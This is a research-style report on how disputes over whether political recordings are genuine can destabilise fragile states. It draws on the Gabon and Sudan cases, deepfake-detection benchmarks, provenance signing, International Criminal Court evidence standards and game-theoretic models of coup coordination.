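# Political consequences of unresolved disputes over whether recordings are real in states with fragile institutions

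## Authenticity disputes, fragile institutions and the question to be tested

An authenticity dispute is a public disagreement over whether a recording is genuine, altered, fabricated or attributed to the wrong person. The best-known political example comes from Gabon, where the government released a video of President Ali Bongo on 31 December 2018. Bongo had been out of public view for months after a stroke, and many viewers thought the stiff figure in the video was an AI forgery. A week later, soldiers attempted a coup and cited the video as one of their reasons. *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn't the deepfakes themselves* (MIT Technology Review, 2019) reports that later forensic analysis found no manipulation in the video.

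Many writers have taken the episode as evidence that doubt about a recording can destabilize a government even when the recording is real. That may be right, but instability after a disputed recording can also have other causes. Forgeries that people believe cause harm, genuine recordings sometimes show things that would enrage anyone, and some governments are close to falling before any video appears. The question is how much of the instability comes from the doubt itself.

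### Deepfakes, cheapfakes and two kinds of false doubt

A deepfake is video, audio or an image that someone has made or altered with machine learning so that a person seems to say or do what they did not. A cheapfake misleads people without using AI. Paris and Donovan (2019) coined the term, which they write as "cheap fake", in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* to argue that successful deception has never required advanced technology. The techniques they list include Photoshop, lookalikes, speeding footage up or slowing it down, and presenting old footage in a new context.

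Finding no trace of AI in a clip does not show that the clip is authentic. Paris told MIT Technology Review that methods for detecting deepfakes would have missed two viral videos from 2018 and 2019, of the journalist Jim Acosta and the American politician Nancy Pelosi, because only their speed had been changed. Journalists had to expose them, which worked only to the extent that people trusted journalists.

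The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by falsely calling a genuine recording fake. The idea comes from *Deep Fakes*, by two American law professors, Chesney and Citron (2019). They argue that once the public learns that machines can produce convincing video of things that never happened, a politician can call a real and damaging recording a deepfake, and the audience will have a reason to hesitate that it would not have had ten years earlier. Successfully teaching the public about deepfakes therefore increases the dividend, as Chesney and Citron pointed out. Their argument was a forecast in 2019, and survey experiments have since tested it on voters.

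A perceived deepfake is a genuine recording that members of the public believe is AI-made, whether or not anyone in power told them so. Mohamed (2025) introduced the term in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, a study of Sudan's civil war, because the liar's dividend did not cover everything that happened there. When a recording of the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol leaked in mid-2023, he called it an AI fabrication. The recording was authentic, and Mohamed treats the denial as a classic liar's dividend. A perceived deepfake can arise without a false denial. Gabon's government wanted viewers to believe its video, but viewers and the president's rivals disbelieved it. Penalties for false denials would not have prevented that disbelief, even if they deterred politicians like Ardol.

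### What keeps a dispute open

An authenticity dispute is unresolved if no finding settles it in time to affect events. Timing matters because coups and riots take hours or days, and a sound forensic report that arrives two months later is useful mainly as a historical record. A dispute can stay open because the evidence is too poor, because no examiner is trusted by both sides, or because a party refuses to accept the result.

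Footage from a conflict is ordinarily poor evidence. Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, an article on evidence before the International Criminal Court, describes how it gets that way. Suppose a witness uses a phone to film the aftermath of an air strike. A messaging application may strip out the metadata, the embedded record of when and on what device the file was made. Compression erases traces that an analyst could have used, and reposting separates the clip from the person who filmed it. The platform may then delete the original under its rules on violent content. These changes happen without any intent to deceive, but an accused commander can cite them to challenge the footage.

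The usual remedies only partly resolve these disputes. Investigators can compute a hash, a digital fingerprint of the file, but a matching hash shows only that nobody has changed the file since it was collected, not that it was authentic to begin with. Detection software returns probabilities and can flag genuine material as fake when it has been compressed or resized. Authentication may also require original devices, platform records, a laboratory and an expert witness, while alleging that a clip might be fake requires almost nothing, a difference Dashti calls a cost asymmetry.

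The lack of a trusted examiner is a different problem, which better files would not solve. Internet Without Borders reports in *Gabon* that the country's authorities censored news sites that questioned the president's health. One of them, Gabon Review, had asked in January 2019 whether the New Year's address was a deepfake. In September 2019 the authorities threatened Bloomberg with legal action for reporting that Bongo was in hospital in the United Kingdom. A government that treats the press like this has little credibility when it vouches for a video of its own leader, and it has weakened the outlets that could have vouched for it independently.

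Refusal to accept a finding is the hardest of these obstacles to remove, because the finding already exists. In March 2024 a member of the Sudanese public used AI to make a recording in which Hemedti, commander of the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, seemed to conspire with civilian politicians before the war. Although the recording was publicly known to be artificial, users went on to share it as authentic, and Mohamed reports that national television helped to spread it. Aviv Ovadya, a disinformation expert, described the opposite case to MIT Technology Review, saying that proving a real thing is real is different from getting the public to believe it.

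### What "fragile institutions" means and how to measure it

In this report, institutions are fragile when courts, the press, electoral bodies and the armed forces are too weak, partisan or distrusted to settle a dispute in a way that rivals accept. Several published indexes measure something close to this, but none measures it exactly.

The Fragile States Index, from the Washington research organisation The Fund for Peace, scores 179 countries on twelve indicators, with totals from 0 to 120 and higher scores meaning more fragility. According to *Fragile States Index Annual Report 2024* (Turner, Haken and colleagues, 2024), software searches between 45 and 50 million articles and reports a year for evidence on each indicator, researchers check the results against statistics from bodies such as the United Nations, and a separate team reviews what happened in each country that year. The most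 relevant indicators here are state legitimacy, which covers public confidence in institutions and the integrity of elections; human rights and rule of law, which covers harassment of the press and politicised judges; factionalised elites; and the security apparatus, which covers mutinies and coups. The 2024 edition, based on data from 2023, gives Sudan 109.3 (second most fragile), Iraq 88.6 (31st) and Gabon 70.2 (79th).

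Gabon's score calls for caution. It is within a tenth of a point of Brazil's 70.3 and better than India's 72.3. The total also includes food supply, refugees, emigration and public services, so a country can have a middling score and still have no one whom both government and opposition would trust to say whether a video is real. The content searches use only English-language sources, which is another reason for caution about a French-speaking country.

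The World Bank changed its own system in July 2026. It used to publish a single list of fragile and conflict-affected situations. The last one, World Bank's *FY26 List of Fragile and Conflict-affected Situations*, has Iraq, Sudan, Syria and Cameroon under conflict and Libya under institutional and social fragility. Gabon is not on it. World Bank's *Fragility, Conflict, and Violence* (2026) sets out the two lists that have replaced it:

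- The conflict list names 24 countries in which at least 20 percent of the population lives in districts with elevated deaths from conflict.
- The Institutional Fragility List takes countries eligible for the Bank's concessional lending and keeps those that score below 3.0 on its assessment of policies and institutions.

Listing war and weak institutions separately helps here, because a dispute over a recording depends more directly on institutions. Still, the institutional list excludes every country that does not qualify for concessional loans, even if its citizens have little trust in its courts.

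*States of Fragility 2025* (2025), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines fragility more broadly, as exposure to risk combined with too little resilience to manage or absorb that risk. It measures fragility with 56 indicators in six dimensions. Of the 177 places it covers, the OECD's *Multidimensional Fragility Dashboard* (2026) puts 18 in extreme and 43 in high fragility. The definition is useful here because a disputed recording is a shock, and the question is why some states absorb it. But the indices are only a first indication for any particular case, which also requires asking who in that country could have ruled on the recording and who would have listened.

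### Why one country settles a clip in days and another never does

Chesney and Citron begin their article with an example of a forgery. In 2018 Emma González, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, appeared in a magazine video tearing up a shooting target. Someone altered the image so that González seemed to tear up the United States Constitution, and it went viral. Chesney and Citron write that journalists exposed it quickly because the genuine image was already in wide circulation, reporters were paying attention to the national argument over guns, and the forgery was crude. Even so, many people believed it.

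Of these reasons, only the crude editing is a feature of the image itself. In a country where the government had blocked the one website that published the original, and where each newspaper belonged to a faction, the tampering would be just as easy to see. But there would be no agreed original to compare the image with, and anyone who pointed out the tampering would do so as a partisan. Chesney and Citron make a related point about intelligence agencies. They say the most capable governments can judge how much weight to give a possible fake, "but not every state has such capable institutions".

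However, outsiders can help resolve some disputes even in fragile states. One version of a speech of more than 25 minutes attributed to Burkina Faso's military ruler, Ibrahim Traoré, got 626,000 likes on Facebook. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact consulted a specialist team at the human rights organisation WITNESS and concluded in *Footage showing Burkina Faso leader is likely deepfake* that the speech was almost certainly AI-made. In May 2025 a video circulated as proof of a coup in Ivory Coast. *Four ridiculous claims on coups in West Africa*, by the West African fact-checking organisation DUBAWA, identified it as 14-year-old footage. Burkina Faso ranks 21st on the Fragile States Index and Ivory Coast 39th.

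Both disputes may have been easier to resolve because the videos were false. A fact-checker can expose recycled footage by finding an older copy, but no comparable find can prove that a recording is genuine. That case has to rest on witnesses and on where the file came from, and weak states have the least to offer on both. The most stubborn disputes in fragile states are therefore likely to concern genuine recordings. A verdict issued in London also still has to reach people in Ouagadougou and persuade them.

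### True status against public belief

Two explanations compete most directly. Under the ambiguity explanation, uncertainty about whether a recording is real causes instability, whether or not the recording is forged. Under the forgery explanation, instability comes from forged recordings that people believe. The table shows which explanation a case of unrest would support, depending on whether the recording is real or forged and what the public believes about it. "Forged" includes cheapfakes.

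| True status | Public believes it genuine | Public believes it forged | Public is divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Neither; any unrest comes from the content | Ambiguity, weakly; there is no forgery, but viewers are sure of their mistake | Ambiguity; the clearest case |
| Forged | Forgery; the clearest case | Neither; the deception failed | Either; it depends on whether believers or doubters acted |
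| Unknown | Forgery if the recording proves false, content if it proves real | Ambiguity, weakly; nobody fell for a forgery | Ambiguity, provisionally; a forgery may still have deceived those who acted |

The weak entries need explaining. People who are certain that a genuine video is fake hold a false belief and act on it, much as victims of a forgery do, although nobody has forged anything. Writers on Gabon tend not to distinguish this from real uncertainty. The two may call for different remedies, because people who are sure, unlike those in doubt, are no longer looking for an answer.

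"The public" is also a simplification, because a few officers can start a coup, and their beliefs then matter more than the average citizen's. A case that falls in the right cell does not prove the explanation either. Recordings of every type also circulate without unrest following, and a collection of dramatic cases leaves those out.

In 2019 the ambiguity explanation had an advantage over the forgery explanation, because the security company Deeptrace Labs could find no instance of a deepfake in a disinformation campaign. Henry Ajder, who helped write its report, told MIT Technology Review that the more tangible threat was the use of the idea of deepfakes to make real things look fake. That advantage has since gone, because there are now real cases of forgery. By October 2023, as Mohamed recounts, a TikTok account was posting cloned recordings of Sudan's former president Omar al-Bashir.

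### Two further rivals, and four questions for every case

According to the content explanation, a genuine recording does damage because of what it shows. If an official is heard ordering a killing, people protest because of the order, even if the official calls the recording fabricated and a dispute follows. According to the existing-crisis explanation, the outcome was coming anyway, and the recording at most affected its timing and provided a pretext. Even accounts that emphasize doubt about authenticity are compatible with this second explanation. MIT Technology Review calls Gabon's situation "already precarious", and MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* describes the plotters as sensing an opportunity in a period of instability.

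It helps to imagine that an examiner everyone trusted had determined within an hour whether the recording was real. If ambiguity was the cause, tension should have fallen whatever the finding. If a forgery was the cause, exposing it should have weakened its effect. If the content was the cause, confirming that the recording was real would have made things worse, and if a crisis was already under way, the finding would have changed little. Nobody can run this experiment on a past coup, but four questions can partly substitute for it.

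1. What is the recording's status as now known? The answer should include who examined it, and whether they had the original file or a copy from social media.
2. Who doubted it, and when? Doubt that first appears in print after the violence cannot have caused the violence. Doubt from the person in the recording suggests a liar's dividend, and doubt from viewers a perceived deepfake.
3. Did those who acted cite the doubt? A mutineer who says "the video is fake" gives a different reason from one who says "the video shows a man unfit to rule", though both have cited the video. Stated reasons can also be pretexts, since people who seize power need something to announce.
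4. What else could have produced the outcome? Plans that predate the recording, an earlier mutiny or a contested election would all count against giving the recording much of the credit.

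## Forensic tests: how far analysis can settle whether a recording is real

Deepfake detection software can be very accurate in good conditions. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) describes one easy case, a fake video in which a former adviser to Ukraine's president seemed to speak straight to the camera with clear sound and no background noise. Disputed recordings from fragile states are often of much lower quality. Many are re-recorded phone calls or footage that has passed through several apps.

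*Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes that year's cases from the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, through which journalists, fact-checkers and human rights workers can send suspect recordings to specialists in media forensics. Wojciak and anlen both work at WITNESS, the human rights organisation that launched the Force in March 2023. Because the recordings are already in doubt when people send them, the cases cannot show how common forgeries are. They are better evidence of where examinations fail.

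### From the file to a finding

An examiner first tries to get the original file. In June 2025 the Force received a clip of Israeli strikes on Borhan Street in Tehran, which someone had made by filming a monitor as it played security camera footage. Refilming had stripped the metadata and obscured the traces that detection tools look for. Experts had the same problem with leaked audio from Bolivia, an alleged WhatsApp conversation in which the former president Evo Morales planned to disrupt the elections. They received a recording of the leak playing on another device.

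The examiner then reads whatever metadata survives and looks for a provenance record, which is signed data attached to a file describing the file's origin and edits. The main technical standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Dashti recommends checking whether the record is valid, whether the signer is trustworthy, and only then examining the record's contents. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered those contents since they were signed. The signer may still have lied, and a camera can sign a truthful record of a staged event.

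Developers train detection tools on genuine and fake examples, and the tools give each new clip a score. Somebody has to choose the score above which a clip counts as fake, and a lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine clips. Many tools analyse faces, which made them ineffective in the Borhan Street case and for a video of the bombing of Tehran's Evin prison. This limitation matters in conflicts, where people often film explosions, fires and night-time operations.

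Detection tools also react to harmless editing. In Georgia, a video served as evidence in a legal case against protesters, and a tool flagged it as AI. The Force's experts found that the tool had reacted to blurred sections and a red circle drawn around a key area. A judge who saw only the score might have concluded that the evidence was fabricated.

For audio, the examiner can compare the disputed voice with authentic samples of the supposed speaker. This tests who is talking, which an AI detector does not. When a leaked call seemed to show the Georgian cleric Dorote Yurashvili withdrawing support for the protests, fact-checkers asked both whether AI had produced the voice and whether it was Yurashvili's. A human impersonator would leave no trace of AI. In another Bolivian case, a leaked recording supposedly captured the businessman Marcelo Claure discussing his influence over the country's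 media. One team generated an AI imitation of Claure's voice and compared it with the leak. Few newsrooms could do that, and the method needs plenty of authentic speech. In a case involving a local journalist in Venezuela, anlen and Wojciak report, there was too little public material to compare.

Checks of place and time depend less on the file's quality. An investigator can match a street to satellite images, compare the weather, or look for a second video of the same event. The Tehran footage at least showed a street to look for. A leaked phone call has no landmarks, and a reverse search for earlier copies usually finds nothing, so fact-checkers may have little besides the detection tools. Confirming the location does not rule out a small alteration. The Force found it exceptionally difficult to detect changes to small regions of otherwise authentic images, including one of Nigerian officials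 at an international conference on African development.

Finally, a person has to weigh the results. A native Spanish-speaking linguist helped confirm that a supposed recording of Morales was authentic by identifying its speech rhythms and grammatical features. But the tools were less accurate in cases involving Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic dialects because the training data lacked them. When the experts did not know the local language either, they had to rely on the tools' results and could not spot a false positive or a missed fake. In one Sudanese case, experts struggled with a conversation because the tool could not process the local language. In another, the detection models failed on a suspected walkie-talkie recording from the civil war because radio speech occupies different frequencies from the speech they had trained on.

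### Why it is harder to show that a clip is not AI-made

One clearly synthetic segment is enough to show that somebody used AI on a recording, but no single observation shows that a recording is authentic. A clip without signs of AI may be genuine. It may also be a cheapfake, a synthetic clip whose signs were removed by compression, or the output of a generator that the detection tool wasn't trained on.

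To show that a clip is authentic, an examiner has to exclude all of these. In a relatively favourable case from Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate dismissed a video of their own public speech as a deepfake. The Force's experts confirmed that it was authentic, but anlen and Wojciak write that supporting the conclusion with evidence was challenging. A public speech has an audience and perhaps other cameras, while the only witnesses to a private call may be the two people on the line, one of whom now denies it. Leaked calls are common in politics, and Wojciak and anlen call audio both the most prevalent and the most challenging type of AI manipulation.

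### How well the tools perform on real-world video

Developers usually test detectors on fakes made in a laboratory. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) instead tested them on deepfakes that circulated in 2024. An openly available video detector that had an AUC of 0.96 in its original tests scored 0.63 on these. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random fake a more suspicious score than a random genuine item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Commercial tools did better, but none reached 90% accuracy. Their lead may not be due to secret methods. The best commercial image detector was right 82% of the time, and Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, reached 81% by better tuning a simple open method.

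Tests on political material are the most relevant here. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 173 social media videos, mostly about American politics, that journalists or fact-checkers had already established as real or fake. Of these, 141 were fake, so calling every video fake would have been right 81.5% of the time. In September 2025, all three commercial video tools were less accurate than that: Incode scored 77.3%, AI or Not 75.1% and Hive Moderation 44.5%.

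Hive Moderation missed 66% of the fakes but, judging by its overall accuracy, wrongly flagged only about 3 of the 32 genuine videos. AI or Not missed 17% of the fakes but, by the same calculation, wrongly flagged about 19 of the 32 genuine videos. The sample is small, but a false positive rate near 60% would make a tool useless for defending a real recording. If the person in the recording could choose which tool to quote, they could use a false positive to dismiss the recording as fake.

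Lin and colleagues also tested ten general chatbots. The four paid ones ranked the videos fairly well, with AUCs from 0.72 to 0.85, while the six free ones did about as well as guessing or worse. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5, judged 37% of the fakes to be real. The paid chatbots can search online, and every video in the collection already had a published verdict, so some of their success may have come from finding it. That would not be possible in the first hours of a new dispute. People consult chatbots in those hours anyway, and one chatbot's verdict figured in a dispute over a video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu.

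More recent tests have looked for the causes of these failures. In *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight detectors on clips from platforms such as TikTok and YouTube, and one detector's accuracy fell to 69%, from 99% on laboratory data. Ordinary additions caused much of the decline. Another detector's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 72.6% when the researchers added subtitles, and to 65.8% with watermarks. With heavy skin smoothing, a common beauty filter, the share of genuine samples that a detector labelled as forged rose from 27.1% to 39.3%. Training on realistic material improved the results, so detectors can recover some of the lost accuracy, at least until new generators appear.

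### Audio, re-recording and unfamiliar languages

Researchers often rate audio detectors by their equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a tool rejects genuine clips as often as it accepts fakes. Guessing gives 50%. Luong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR Challenge 2026*, ran a contest on 102,726 clips, many of which they had compressed, resampled or mixed with music and other sounds. An established open detector had an equal error rate of 42.6%, and the best team's was 5.1%. Detectors can therefore perform well on damaged audio, but the organisers simulated the damage and acknowledge that real apps may alter audio in more complex ways. Half of the genuine clips also came from a public collection on which contestants may already have trained.

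*AT-ADD* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on another contest, which assessed genuine speech from different sources separately. The winning system scored 90.7% averaged over genuine and fake clips. But the top five systems recognised between 17% and 80% of the genuine clips from one difficult collection and rejected the rest. Fakes played through a loudspeaker and recorded again were among the hardest to catch. The five systems caught an average of 83% of them in one set and 87% in another. The Morales file had also been played and re-recorded this way, so passing a detection test is less reassuring for such a file.

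Compression causes further errors. Neural codecs, which compress speech with machine learning, raised one detector's error rate from 8.3% to an average of 23.5% in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026). In those experiments, training detectors on speech that had been through a codec led them to treat the codec's traces as signs of a fake, so they may flag a genuine call because of how an app transmitted it. *AUDDT* (2025) warns of the same side effect for genuine speech cleaned up with enhancement software.

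The evidence on language is more mixed. In *SpeechFake* (2025), detectors trained only on English and Chinese made more errors on other languages, even though they had already encountered every method of generation. A model with earlier exposure to many languages did better. *AUDDT* suggests that what a detector learns carries over to closely related languages but not to unrelated ones. *BabelFake* (2026), however, compared English, German, Italian, French and Spanish and found that none was consistently harder. All five are widely spoken European languages, so this is little evidence about Khmer.

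Xie and colleagues covered the most languages, 58. The top five systems averaged 81.7% on languages with little training data and 86.8% on those with the most, but the winner's scores for the two groups differed by less than two points. For the best systems, recording conditions may therefore matter more than language. A Libyan phone call presents both difficulties. Working on Arabic, Farhadipour, Vukovic and Motlicek (2026) found in *UZH-CL at ArA-DF 2026* that unfamiliar dialects and unfamiliar recording channels required different combinations of detectors.

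### The TRIED benchmark

WITNESS responded to these problems with TRIED, short for Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection Benchmark. It is a checklist for judging tools by how they serve people who have to use them, and it has six criteria:

- **Real-world performance.** The tool should handle compressed, noisy and unfamiliar material. A low-quality video that purportedly showed the Philippine president taking cocaine made detection tools ineffective.
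- **Explanation.** It should explain its results and its limits. Fact-checkers told WITNESS that they find bare confidence scores hard to interpret.
- **Access.** Price, internet connections and technical skill should not exclude the intended users. One voice tool required knowledge of the programming language Python.
- **Fairness.** It should work across languages, regions and skin colours. In a video of a Ghanaian politician, darker skin and heavy compression together hindered detection.
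- **Durability.** Developers should keep the tool up to date, and withdraw it when they stop.
- **Fit with other methods.** The tool should support a wider investigation and not present itself as the final answer.

TRIED produces no score, so it cannot rank tools or predict error rates. It is useful because it prompts questions before anyone relies on a result. These questions matter most for free public detectors, which are easy to reach in a crisis. In Myanmar, online detectors flagged an authentic video of Phyo Min Thein, the former chief minister of Yangon, as fake. Giving more people access to detectors that make this mistake would spread doubt about real recordings further.

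### What a passed test is worth

Suppose a disputed clip is equally likely to be genuine or fake, and a tool flags 90% of fakes and 5% of genuine clips. Out of 100 genuine clips, 95 pass, and out of 100 fakes, 10 pass. A clip that passes therefore has a 95 in 105 chance of being genuine, or about 90%.

Now suppose the audio is noisy and compressed, so the tool catches only 60% of fakes and flags 20% of genuine clips. Then 80 genuine clips and 40 fakes pass, so passing raises the probability that a clip is genuine only from 50% to 67% (80/120). The probability that a flagged clip is fake also drops, from 95% to 75%. These rates are invented, but the tests above include worse ones.

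People in a political dispute rarely start out giving a recording a 50% chance of being real. The table shows how much the same test result should change the estimate of someone who thinks the recording is probably fake, someone who is undecided, and someone who is nearly sure it is real.

| Belief that the clip is genuine, before the test | After it passes, clean recording | After it passes, degraded recording |
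|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 33% |
| 50% | 90% | 67% |
| 90% | 99% | 95% |

The sceptic should conclude that a clean recording is probably real, but with a degraded one, the sceptic can accept the test result, reason correctly and still think the clip is probably fake. A dispute can therefore stay open even if nobody is stubborn or dishonest. The calculation assumes that both sides accept the tool's error rates, but often nobody has measured those rates on comparable recordings.

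Running more tools helps less than expected because they can make the same mistakes. In the contest Xie and colleagues organised, a majority vote among the top three speech systems scored 89.9%, slightly below the winner alone. Other kinds of evidence, such as a witness or a second recording, are more likely to add new information.

### Provenance records and the people who cannot sign

Instead of looking for signs of forgery afterwards, a camera can sign a genuine recording at the moment of capture. Detection gets harder as generators improve, whereas a signature does not depend on how realistic the fakes are. But signing also affects the recordings that have no signature. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, model the effect with this formula for the probability that an unsigned recording is genuine once it has passed a detector:

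(1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) / [(1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) + π(1 − s)]

Here π is the share of circulating political recordings that are synthetic, and c is the share of genuine recordings that carry a valid provenance record. The detector catches a share s of fakes and wrongly flags a share f of genuine recordings. The model assumes that forgers cannot fake a provenance record. If half of all recordings are synthetic and none carry a provenance record, the formula gives 90%, as in the earlier example.

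If 300 of 1,000 recordings are synthetic and none are signed, the better of the two tools above passes 665 of the 700 genuine recordings and 30 fakes, so a recording that passes has a 96% probability of being genuine. If 90% of the genuine recordings are signed, only 70 remain unsigned, and about 67 of those pass. The same 30 fakes also pass, so an unsigned recording that passes now has only a 69% probability of being genuine, even though the detector is no worse and fakes are no more common. With the error rates for degraded audio, the probability falls from 82% to 32%.

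Darapaneni and colleagues regard distrust of unsigned recordings as the way provenance is supposed to work, since it gives people a reason to sign. A political campaign that wants people to believe its recordings will sign them. That reasoning is sound for anyone who can choose to sign, but many people in fragile states will not have that choice. They include a witness with an old phone, a villager whose only way of sending a video is an app that strips the provenance record, and an official who leaks a recording and could be identified by the data attached to it. anlen and Wojciak expect digital divides to rule out universal adoption.

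The formula still works for these people if c is the share of signed recordings among sources like the one in question. Where hardly anyone can sign, c is close to zero, a missing signature means almost nothing, and the figure stays at 96%. But viewers may wrongly apply what they know about recordings in general and arrive at 69%. Dashti similarly proposes that courts ordinarily treat the absence of a provenance record as neutral, especially for older, reposted or conflict-zone material. They should give it weight only if there should have been a record or if someone appears to have removed it.

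Governments, by contrast, will find signing easy. A president's press office can buy a suitable camera and sign every video, but sceptics must then trust whoever controls the camera and the signing key. In Gabon, that would have been the government, whose word was already in doubt. Darapaneni and colleagues also concede that viewers in their model revise their beliefs rationally, which most voters may not do, and that few recordings carried provenance records in 2026.

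### Laboratories, deadlines and courts

To settle a dispute, a finding must also come from an examiner both sides accept. State laboratories may have the best access to seized phones and original files, but they answer to a government that may be a party to the dispute. The quarrel over laboratory findings in the Indian state of Manipur was partly about this problem. Foreign specialists are more independent of the local parties, but there are few of them. The Rapid Response Force relies on more than forty experts and members who donate their time and models. Some have declined cases when the recording was too poor for a reliable result.

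Detection tools also need continuing support. Lin and colleagues tested three detectors from a finished research programme run by the American defence agency DARPA. One missed 97% of the fake political videos and another missed all of them, perhaps because their developers had built them for older and narrower kinds of forgery. A government that never replaces its detector could soon have an official laboratory that accepts nearly every fake as real.

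Forensic analysis may also come too late. In Gabon, a week passed between the president's video and the attempted coup. An examiner may need longer than that just to obtain an original file, and the results may still be inconclusive, as they were for low-quality recordings from Nigeria, Uganda and Venezuela, even with expert help. Governments can act faster. Indian rules of February 2026 give platforms three hours to respond to government or court orders about content, down from thirty-six. In a country with weak courts, a similar rule would let officials have a recording removed before anyone independent had examined it.

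International courts work on a much longer timescale and can insist on better arguments. No chamber of the International Criminal Court has yet decided a fully developed claim that evidence was AI-made, so the best available guide is a proposal by Dashti, which builds on the Court's existing rules. It has three stages:

1. The party that offers a recording explains where it came from, how investigators collected and preserved it, and what AI processing they know of. A recording that is central to the case needs a stronger foundation than one that merely adds background.
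2. The party that objects gives a specific reason for doubt, such as a missing original, conflicting versions or a documented alert from a detector about a particular segment. It is not enough to point out that deepfakes exist.
3. The judges choose a proportionate response. They can order disclosure, hear an expert, ask for corroboration, give the recording less weight or, exceptionally, exclude it.

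The second stage is delicate because the Court's statute forbids shifting the burden of proof to the accused. Dashti proposes that an accused person would have to give a reason for closer examination, but would not have to prove that the recording is fake. The requirement would be lighter when the other side holds the original file. For example, the Court relied on execution videos from Libya in its 2017 arrest warrant for the militia commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli. Under Dashti's proposal, a defendant could not dismiss such videos just by saying that execution footage can be fabricated, and prosecutors would not have to explain why footage from 2017 lacks a modern provenance record.

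Judges can also admit a recording but give it limited weight until other evidence supports it. Soldiers deciding whether to obey a president, or crowds deciding whether to march, have no such procedure. They may have to act before they know whether the recording is real, and the politician who calls it fake does not have to give them a specific reason.

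## Theory: how doubt about a recording could move soldiers, crowds and voters

An officer who hears that a coup has begun must guess what the other officers will do. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argued that these guesses strongly influence who wins, drawing on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts from 1950 to 2000. Nobody wants to end up on the losing side, so each officer joins the side they expect the others to join. Game theorists call this a coordination game.

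Singh argues that the side that looks certain to win a coup is the one that wins it. Two older views instead treat a coup as a battle, which the stronger force wins, or as an election, which the more popular side wins. According to a review in Australian Outlook, successful plotters bluff senior officers into thinking that most of the army has already defected, which Singh calls "making a fact". If enough officers believe the bluff, it comes true. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that this can work because people on the ground can hardly tell whether a coup is succeeding, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

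Broadcasts matter here because they create common knowledge, which is information that everyone knows, everyone knows that others know, and so on. Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first* traces this part of Singh's argument to the work of Michael Chwe. A rumour that the president is dying may reach every barracks without any officer knowing who else has heard it. If the president looks wrong on national television, every officer knows that the others probably saw it too.

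Singh found a strong correlation between whether a coup succeeded and the plotters' ability to appear in control. The correlation alone doesn't prove the theory, since plotters with high rank and many troops would find it easier both to seize the broadcaster and to win.

### When a suspicious video tips an officer

Suppose an officer gains 1 by joining a coup that succeeds, loses 2 by joining one that fails, and gets 0 by staying out. If the coup succeeds with probability p, joining is worth p − 2(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above two-thirds.

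Suppose also that the coup has a 90% chance of success if the president is incapacitated and a 30% chance if the president is fit. An officer who gives incapacity a probability of q then puts the chance of success at 0.3 + 0.6q. This exceeds two-thirds, the level above which joining is worthwhile, when q is above about 61%. At first the officer thinks incapacity is 50% likely, so the coup has a 60% chance of success, joining is worth −0.2, and the officer stays out. Then the palace releases a video that looks faked, and the officer's estimate of incapacity rises to 70%. The chance of success is now 72% and joining is worth 0.16, so the officer joins even though nobody has shown that the video is fake.

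A move from 50% to 70% implies that such an odd video is about 2.3 times as likely to appear if the president is incapacitated as if the president is fit. The table applies the same ratio to officers who started with different beliefs.

| Belief in incapacity before the video | Belief after it | Chance of success after it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 60% | Stays out |
| 50% | 70% | 72% | Joins because of the video |
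| 65% | 81% | 79% | Would have joined anyway |

The video changes the decision only for officers who started between about 40% and 61%. Even in a model that favours the ambiguity explanation, doubt changes the decision only where officers already had serious worries about the president, so whenever that explanation is right, the existing-crisis explanation is also partly right.

The result also depends on the payoffs. The example treats staying out as safe, but Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that undecided officers hurry to join because the winners purge the losers. If staying out of a successful coup has a payoff of -1, the officer should join once success is more than 50% likely, which requires believing only that incapacity is more than 33% likely. An officer who already thought incapacity was 50% likely would not have waited for the video. Capozza also argues that plotters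 launch a coup as soon as their prospects justify the risk. If so, a suspicious video may often bring forward a coup that was likely to happen later.

The officer is concerned with the president's health, and the video's authenticity is only a clue to it. Suppose the officer thinks incapacity is 90% likely if the video is fake and 50% likely if it is genuine. An officer who thought the video equally likely to be fake or genuine would then put incapacity at 70%, as in the example. If a trusted examiner found the video genuine, the officer's belief would fall back to 50% and the officer would stay out. If the examiner found it fake, the belief would rise to 90%, and the chance of success to 84%. Settling the dispute would therefore keep this officer out only if the examiner found the video genuine, and even a video that everyone accepted as genuine could prompt the officer to act if the president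 looked ill enough in it.

### When doubt protects the ruler

So far, success has depended only on the president's health. Now suppose a coup needs two garrison commanders and fails if either moves alone. Both have seen the video and think incapacity is 70% likely, so a joint attempt would have a 72% chance of success. But neither knows how the other read the video. A commander who thinks the other is 80% likely to move puts the chance of success at 0.8 × 72%, or about 58%, and stays in barracks. To join, each commander has to be about 93% sure that the other will move. Both may therefore remain loyal even if each privately thinks the president is probably incapacitated.

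Economists study the same problem with many players in models called global games. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) describes the standard version. The regime has a strength θ, and it falls if the share of people who join the revolt is at least θ. If θ is 0 or less, the regime falls even if nobody joins, and if θ is above 1, it survives even if everybody does. If θ is in between and everyone knows it exactly, either everyone joins because everyone else is joining, or nobody joins because nobody else is, and the model doesn't determine which.

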